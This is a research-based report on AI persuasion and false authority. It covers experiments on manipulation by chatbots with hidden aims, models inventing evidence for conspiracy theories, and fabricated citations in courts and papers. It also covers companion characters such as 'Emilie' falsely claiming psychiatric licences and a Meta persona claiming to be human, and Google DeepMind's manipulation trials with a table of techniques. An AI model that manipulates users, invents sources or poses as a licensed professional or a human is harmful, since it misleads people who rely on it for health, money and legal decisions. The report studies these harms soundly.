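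Making many claims is probably not manipulation in itself if the claims are true and relevant and the person has time to consider them. It comes much closer to manipulation when the persuader knows that people can't check the claims and takes no care to get them right.

### From opinions to actions

AI models can persuade people to take action, which a change of opinion alone may not lead them to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

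The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. An AI that could combine all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

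This makes it harder to generalise from the debating experiments. Some strategies in the petition study were also closer to manipulation than to listing facts. They included stirring up emotion, getting people to agree to small things before larger ones, and making them anticipate regret if they did nothing. Each can be harmless, as when a friend says you will be sorry if you miss a deadline. But the gym's guilt trip is the same kind of tactic, and counting signatures doesn't show whether people signed because they saw a good reason or because they felt pushed.

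### True facts and false conclusions

A persuader's success is easier to judge when the conclusion is probably false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls people by spraying chemicals from aircraft. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking.

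In the first of the four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than those who heard the case against.

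The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change belief by 40 points or more. When the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and had it correct its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In another experiment, arguments against a theory greatly reduced people's willingness to post in its favour, while arguments for it affected what they would post much less.

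When researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in conspiracies by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against them. The smaller increase came partly from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. The model was also less convincing when it did argue for the theory.

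The last experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused. It tried to promote the theory in only about one in five conversations and more often argued against it, so the people it was told to convince ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Developers can therefore make a model resist this kind of instruction, but those behind the other three models hadn't done so.

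Telling the model to be truthful didn't remove the effect completely, because the model could still pick true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and Liang and colleagues also found it in their simulated shop.

People disagree about whether choosing true facts for a hidden purpose is manipulation, since the listener can check every statement. Suppose the gym's chatbot truthfully tells the woman that people lose fitness within weeks of giving up exercise, but doesn't mention that the council pool next door costs half as much. She knows the gym is selling something and can look for alternatives. If she gets the same facts from a health advice service that the gym secretly pays, she has no reason to wonder what is missing, so the hidden aim has weakened her reasoning even though every statement was true.

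A useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would survive if the person learned who had chosen the facts and why. A lawyer's speech in court is also selective, but it passes the test because the jury already knows whose side the lawyer is on and hears from the other side too.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested a case closer to the paid health adviser. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to deal with a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics.

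In the decisions about money, 61.4 percent of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.3 percent after one with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 62.3 and 35.8 percent. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent.

The psychological tactics made almost no difference to these results. A company might therefore do harm just by giving an assistant a goal that conflicts with the customer's, even if it never studies manipulation. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the money decisions, 13 percent of those who talked to the assistant without special tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 percent of those who talked to the one with tactics.

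This study is better evidence about manipulation than the debating experiments, because the AI hid its aim and the aim was bad for the user. But the study was small, and participants couldn't lose any money. People may be more careful with their own. Some people also moved to a harmful option when using the neutral assistant, without being manipulated. Google DeepMind has since run its own trials of manipulation.

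### Influence outside the laboratory

Most of the other experiments measured persuasion, whether or not it was manipulative, so someone who changes her mind because of good evidence counts the same as someone who gives in under pressure. A ten-point shift in opinion might even leave people better informed. The researchers also paid people to read and answer an AI's messages, whereas hardly anyone reads and answers messages from a political campaign.

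Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that AI can persuade people. But he argues that getting their attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a real saving, but it doesn't suggest that AI gives campaigns a new kind of power over voters.

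The strongest support for Simon's view came in November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

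Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The participants came from the same pool, so unusual stubbornness doesn't explain why the hidden version had so little effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument.

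In this study, people's views changed much more when the AI argued openly and had their attention, which also complicates the common assumption that hidden influence is the most powerful kind. The hidden version may have been weak because people seldom talk to chatbots about economic policy, which gave the AI few chances to argue.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models. If they worked as well outside experiments as in them, the effects should be visible, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but warns that this is surprisingly hard to know. Building a relationship and spreading an ideology are also forms of influence, and an experiment with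 a fifteen-minute chat about policy doesn't measure them.

One reply to Simon is that AI systems may soon get people's attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported before the 2026 US midterm elections that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. Kalla's experiment shows that being present in people's lives isn't enough by itself to persuade them, at least on one policy over eight weeks. But even a shift of 1 percentage point among a million users would be 10,000 people, which could decide a close election if all the chatbots pushed the same way and the effect lasted until polling day.

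In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI's ability to influence people is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it. Simon's point about attention would still apply to a stronger model unless that model was also better at getting attention, and the experiments on current models can't settle whether it would be.

The objection about attention is weakest outside politics. A campaign has to interrupt people who are thinking about something else, but the woman at the gym opened the chat herself and has to use the chatbot to get what she came for. People who ask a shopping assistant what to buy, or tell a companion app about their marriage, have also already given it their attention. Kalla's finding about economic policy may not apply to them. Sabour and colleagues' experiment is closer to their situation, but it used imaginary choices.

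## How AI systems present false sources, credentials and identities

People can check a persuader's reasons only if they have the means, and often they don't. A van driver can't test whether an allergy tablet will slow his reactions, so he looks for signs that his adviser is reliable, such as a certificate on the pharmacy wall or a reference to a clinical trial. Relying on such signs is sensible, and everyone has to do it regularly.

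Such signs are useful because they are normally hard to get without the thing they stand for.

| Sign | What normally stands behind it |
|---|---|
| A citation | A document that anyone can look up |
| A licence number | An exam, an entry in a public register and a board that can strike the holder off |
| A name and job title | A person who has to answer for the advice |
| A confident manner | A speaker who has checked, or who will lose face if wrong |

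A language model can write sources, credentials and identities that do not exist. A licence number, for example, is only a short run of letters and digits, and a model can generate one as easily as the word "hello".

People can take even the length of an answer as a sign of reliability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people tended to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the longer answers were no more accurate. A chatbot can write a full page about a tablet in seconds whether or not it has the facts, so the page's length isn't the sign of thought it probably would be if a pharmacist had written it.

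### How a model invents a source

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, analyze an AI-generated citation for a nonexistent paper on single-session therapy. The first author listed has published real research on single-session treatments for teenagers, and the two co-authors have written papers with that researcher. The title reuses words from the titles of their real papers, the volume number fits the year, and the DOI (a code that identifies a publication online) begins like those of other papers in the same journal.

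The model writes a citation one likely token at a time, as it writes everything else. The topic makes certain authors likely, those authors make certain co-authors and title words likely, and so on down to the page numbers. Unless the product also runs a search, nothing checks whether the parts belong together. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation checks, calls the mismatched results "Frankenstein" citations. The model is more likely to cite a famous paper correctly than an obscure one.

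Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20 percent of the 176 references didn't exist, and 45 percent of the real ones contained errors, so fewer than half of the references were fully correct. Connecting a model to a database reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools connected to databases hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Newer tools may do better.

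### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. That answer was worthless because the same process had produced the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

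Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of cases Charlotin logs has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Less than eight weeks into the fourth quarter, he had found 117. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

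Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how often filings contain invented cases, because it includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin also notes that it leaves out fake citations with no link to AI and includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A fall in the count could mean that lawyers file fewer invented cases, or that judges have stopped remarking on them. The first explanation seems more likely, since models have improved and lawyers now know the risk.

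A lawyer can rely on a precedent invented by AI without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who relied on an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understands that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Someone who distrusts chatbots may still trust the top of a search page, which for years contained only links to existing pages.

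Invented cases are also the easiest kind of false legal authority to catch. The Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, has a free lookup tool that shows whether a case exists. The tool can't show whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, so someone has to read the case. It also can't show whether a higher court has since overturned the decision. If better models cite real cases that don't support the argument instead of inventing cases, Charlotin's count will fall faster than the number of misled judges.

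### Invented references in reports and research

The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for a 237-page report on its welfare system, which it published in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, said the report was "full of fabricated references". Newsday (2025) reports that these included academic papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

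In the revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an AI model from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. A month later, reporters found fabricated research in another Deloitte report, this one for a government in Canada.

Deloitte may be right that its findings stand without the sources it cited. If so, those sources weren't supporting the findings, and the report misled readers about what was. An official deciding whether to act on the report would reasonably have assumed from the footnotes that someone had read the research.

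Naddaf and Quill report a similar case in science. Early in 2026 Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published it, and the DOI didn't lead to his work. The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, said ChatGPT had suggested the reference and it had slipped in during drafting. He said the error didn't affect the paper's conclusions, and the journal corrected the paper in March.

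Cabanac noticed because the citation included his name. A dentist reading the paper would have seen only a reference to *Nature*, which is one of the strongest signs of reliability a citation can have.

#### How common they are

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 111 million references from 2.5 million papers appeared in databases of published research. They estimate that the four collections of papers they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, using the trend through August to project the rest of the year. By August, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 0.21 percent on a biology preprint server to 1.91 percent on a social science one.

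Automated audits like this can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. If software drops a space while reading a PDF, a valid identifier can look invented. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by comparing each collection with itself over time. If their software failed to find 10 in every 1,000 references from before ChatGPT and 14 in every 1,000 from 2025, they would count only the extra 4 as hallucinated, because software errors should affect both periods equally.

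Other audits differ on how many papers are affected. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Naddaf and Quill, working with Grounded AI, found invalid references in 65 of about 4,000 publications from 2025, about one in 62. Their sample covered all subjects and included books and conference papers, and they counted any reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. The true rate for 2025 is therefore uncertain by a factor of about seven, but both Topaz's team and Zhao and colleagues found a sharp rise from mid-2024.

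Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in fake references came from papers that mixed a few of them with many real ones, which makes them harder to notice than an entirely made-up paper. HealthDay quotes Topaz on one exception, a paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. He adds that other papers have already cited some of the fabricated work. A doctor writing clinical guidelines could then find the same invented study in several places and take that as confirmation.

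Invented citations also tend to name well-known researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could match the supposed author to a real person, that person had on average 68.8 percent more publications than authors named in comparable real citations. This is probably because those names appear more often in a model's training data. Readers are also more likely to trust a citation with a name they know.

#### Whether journals catch them

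The evidence on whether journals catch hallucinated references before publication seems to conflict. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. But Shockman says his company's tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them.

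Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Her account is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who looked only at preprints that journals went on to publish. Editors may reject many suspicious papers while seldom correcting the reference lists of those they accept.

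Scholars disagree about how serious an offence it is to cite an invented source. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that it isn't plagiarism, because it gives credit instead of taking it, and that it usually isn't fabrication of data either. But in a review that counts and summarises earlier studies, the citations are the data, and a made-up study changes the result just as a made-up patient would in a clinical trial. That seems right, although an author who didn't know the reference was false has been careless rather than fraudulent.

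### The psychiatrist called Emilie

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with characters that other users have created. On 1 May 2026 the state of Pennsylvania sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, for the unlawful practice of medicine. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), one of its investigators opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry".

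The investigator chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help him, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

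It then claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to hold a licence there too and to have worked in Philadelphia. It gave the licence number PS306189, which is not a valid number for practising medicine in the state.

Pennsylvania didn't need a new law about AI to bring its suit. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that the suit relies on the Medical Practice Act, which is decades old. The act forbids anyone to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence, and the state can ask a court to stop offenders without showing that anyone "is individually injured". The state can therefore act on the deception alone. Lawmakers evidently thought a fake doctor should be stopped before a patient gets hurt, and this approach avoids the dispute over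 whether deception harms someone who isn't otherwise hurt by it.

#### The defence that it is fiction

According to Value The Markets' *Pennsylvania Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot Signals Legal Changes for Medical Practice*, Character.AI responded that its characters are for entertainment and role-play and that notices in the chat make clear they are fictional.

This argument has some merit. Nobody prosecutes an actor for playing a surgeon on television, and "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a game. A writer might want a psychiatrist character to practise dialogue with. One user can also account for many of the 45,500 interactions, and some users surely knew they were playing, so the figure doesn't show how many people were deceived.

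But an actor who plays a doctor doesn't diagnose viewers who write in with symptoms. The investigator described feelings that a real patient might have, then asked what a doubtful patient would ask to check that the doctor was real, and the character confirmed that it was. A notice that the conversation is fiction doesn't help much if the character contradicts it whenever someone asks. In *When AI plays doctor* (Basile, 2026), the lawyer Seann Malloy says that what matters is whether patients wrongly believe they are in contact with a licensed professional.

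It is also unclear who practised medicine, if anyone did. A user created Emilie, the model generated the answers, and the company supplied both the model and the website. A court could decide that a company offers medical assessments itself when it lets characters offer them, or that the licensing law covers only people.

Pennsylvania wants a preliminary injunction to stop Character.AI's characters from posing as licensed professionals while its lawsuit continues (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). Duane Morris noted in May that no court had ruled on the allegations. By late October, Character.AI was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so this case may still continue. Moen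 adds that no court has yet found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, but Pennsylvania doesn't have to prove either.

#### Other sites and other suits

Other platforms have had the same problem as Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how the news organisation Spotlight PA examined ten popular companion and role-play chatbots and found that characters on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. A Talkie character called "Dr. Jenna", with more than 1,300 followers, gave the number "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed in the same circumstances, so developers can evidently prevent such claims.

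Some of the five results are more damning than others. "Dr. Jenna" was already available for anyone to find, but on Replika the reporter had to create the character. That character first said it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who writes the lie himself is much less likely to believe it, although a lonely person who has talked to the same character for months might forget what he made up.

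Kindroid told Spotlight PA that when a user asks a character set up as a physician for a licence number, the model makes up a plausible one to match the role, just as it would make up a case citation. The model can't consult the medical board's register, but people treat a licence as a reason to stop asking questions.

Two people have also sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. In a July 2026 suit, Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He also says the advice often came with spiritual guidance (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October, David Rosenthal alleged that ChatGPT had helped him choose medications and doses and had reassured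 him when he ignored his doctor. He says he ended up in hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals. Winters argues that it has nevertheless gone beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence. His claim is broader than a complaint about an invented licence number, because a chatbot could practise medicine without calling itself a doctor. If courts accept the argument, they will have to distinguish giving medical information from practising medicine, which is hard because a doctor's advice may match a sentence in a medical textbook.

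### Impersonation and chatbots that pass as people

Chatbots can also present real doctors' credentials as their own. After Pennsylvania filed its suit, the television station WNEP tried a chatbot and got a real physician's licence number, according to a list of news coverage from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. A patient who looked up that number would have found a valid licence and might have trusted the chatbot more as a result.

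Institutions can lose control of their names in the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital rights group that journalists often quote. In June 2026, EFF employee Josh Richman complained in an article carried by Techdirt's *hallucinations* that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The invented names made the site's articles look reported, and the EFF's real name made them look authoritative. Deliberate impersonation, such as cloning an executive's voice to order a payment, is a more familiar crime, but these quotes could have appeared without anyone having the EFF in mind.

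People are not good at telling cloned voices from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played short recordings to listeners, who judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

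People may do worse than chance at telling a machine from a human in text conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, then decided which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. Whoever writes the system prompt therefore has a lot of control over whether users can tell they are talking to a machine. Models have improved since, and these participants knew to look for a machine, while a customer on a pharmacy's website usually isn't looking for one.

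Asking a chatbot whether it is a person does not protect users if the model stays in character. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman had repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was a real person. It gave him an address in New York and invited him to visit. He fell on the way and died. A notice at the top of the chat had warned that the messages were generated by AI, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

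### Whether warnings reduce reliance

Companies usually answer complaints about false authority by pointing to a disclaimer. Some put it in the chat, while others leave it in the terms of service, where few users will see it. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she isn't convinced users take in disclaimers. She compares people who ask chatbots about symptoms with people who type their symptoms into Google.

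Kraschnewski's doubt is an opinion, but some evidence supports it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, telling people that an answer came from an AI didn't reduce its effect on them. Those experiments didn't involve an AI posing as a doctor, though, and learning that "Dr. Jenna" is software matters much more to a patient than learning that advice about a quarrel came from a machine does to someone who already suspected it.

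Warnings seem to work better when they are part of the answer and refer to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. With either phrase, people still followed some of the wrong answers.

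A standing disclaimer gives the same warning about every answer, right or wrong. The van driver can't use it to decide which answer to check, so he'll probably learn to ignore it. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of each explanation to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This depends on the model having a usable measure of its own uncertainty and on the developer letting the model express it. It also doesn't address false identities. A chatbot that poses as a doctor and admits to being unsure about a dose may sound even more like a good doctor, because people also take honest doubt as a sign that someone can be trusted.

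Checking citations and licences makes more sense than warning users about them. A product can look up every reference before it shows the answer, and refuse to generate licence numbers. UNC Law Library describes a court rule that puts part of this duty on people, requiring them to verify that the authorities cited in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule works for lawyers, who have the training and databases to check and can lose their careers if they don't, but it would be unfair to expect the same of a patient.

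### Laws on titles and therapy

US states have begun to regulate this problem. Some prohibit AI systems from appearing to be licensed professionals, and others prohibit them from doing those professionals' work.

| Law | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, written before chatbots | Practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence |
| California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Words or titles in an AI product, or in its advertising, that imply a licensed person is giving the care or advice |
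| Nevada's AB 406, from 2025 | Presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care, or offering one programmed to do so |
| Illinois's therapy law, from 2025 | Offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |

AB 489 applies to both developers and the companies that deploy their models. A pharmacy's chatbot may explain that a tablet causes drowsiness, but it may not call itself "Dr" while doing so. The law removes a false reason to trust useful information without restricting the information itself. Professional licensing boards enforce the law and can check for violations by reading what the chatbot calls itself. Each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

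The law is less clear when a user makes up the character. It refers to terms in the "functionality" of an AI system, which could well include a character that tells strangers it is a psychiatrist. It is less obvious that "functionality" should include a private character whose doctorate the user has just typed in, as the Spotlight PA reporter did on Replika. A company could avoid the question by making every character drop its role when someone asks for a licence.

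California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it human. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March 2026 that would require frequent reminders that a chatbot is artificial, but White reported in June that the House committee hadn't voted on it.

Therapy chatbots face stricter rules. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The laws differ in what they cover. In Illinois, licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as keeping records, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can cost up to 10,000 dollars.

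The argument for regulating more than titles is that someone in distress may treat a patient, attentive chatbot as a therapist whatever it calls itself, because people can feel understood without seeing a licence. If so, the false authority comes from how the conversation feels, and a law like AB 489 would leave most of the danger in place.

The argument against a ban is that it would also cover honest products. A chatbot that openly calls itself software, describes a standard exercise for anxiety and gives a crisis line's number doesn't fabricate anything. Without it, someone who can't afford a therapist or faces a wait of several months may get no help, or may turn to a general chatbot that talks about the same feelings without calling it therapy. A state could find out which effect is larger by following people who lose access to such a product. Until someone does, the evidence better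 supports a ban on false titles.

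## How these harms are tested for before release

The companion apps that gave out false licence numbers were already open to the public when reporters tried them. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before release, while the developer can still change it.

Developers can measure a model's propensity, meaning how often it behaves in a certain way, such as trying to frighten a customer, by reading its answers. They can also measure its efficacy, meaning how far its behaviour changes what people believe or do, but this requires human participants.

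### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Google DeepMind published some of the results in its November 2025 safety report on the model. The counts of manipulative techniques and the full comparison of subjects and countries followed in March 2026.

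In the British finance study, participants split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, learned more about the funds and then chose again. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one without that side effect. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition.

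The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the second, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. People in the third condition read a set of cards that also favoured one side, and didn't talk to an AI.

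The study counted eight techniques. The examples here are invented.

| Technique | What a pharmacy's chatbot might say |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your children need you well, and you're letting them down." |
| Appeal to fear | "An allergy like yours could kill you tonight." |
| Othering and maligning | "People who buy the cheap brand don't care about anyone's safety." |
| Doubt in one's surroundings | "Doctors and newspapers won't tell you the truth about allergies." |
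| Doubt in one's own perception | "You only think the old tablets worked." |
| False promise | "You'll never sneeze again." |
| Pressure to conform | "Every other driver has switched. Why haven't you?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | "These will be gone by midnight." |

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a person moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100. They counted it as reversed if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards were promoting.

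The researchers also measured whether people would take free actions, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser, and actions involving money. People could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra £1 on their investment strategy or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups and supplements didn't exist, and the researchers told everyone so afterwards.

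#### What the trials found

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 percent of people who read the cards change their minds, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 percent of people who talk to the AI change their minds, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the AI and the cards had the same effect.

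In each cell below, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second for the model with only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief reversed | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
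| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI had its largest effects on beliefs about finance. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, about 65 percent switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 35 percent of those who read the cards. The effects on behavior were smaller. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

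These ratios depend heavily on how persuasive the cards were. In finance, the cards strengthened 17 percent of beliefs and the model told to manipulate strengthened 49 percent. In health, the figures were 58 and 59 percent. The model strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health than in finance, but its ratio in health was close to 1 because the cards did about as well. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found the health cards convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. They also note that participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it more cautious.

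The trials had no condition in which an honest chatbot explained both options fairly. If someone moved money to the risky fund, the model may have manipulated her, or the conversation may have helped her understand the funds better than a few cards could. For this reason, the study calls its measure "persuasive efficacy".

#### More manipulation, but not reliably more effect

An AI judge checked the policy conversations for the eight techniques. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when the researchers had told the model to use them, and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't. A business that gives a chatbot a sales target may therefore get some manipulation without asking for it, even if the business also tells the chatbot not to deceive anyone.

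The model told to manipulate used these techniques more than three times as often, but on public policy it was not significantly better at changing beliefs or getting people to act. It did better on one of the two belief measures in finance and on both in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and casting doubt on outside sources were associated with more.

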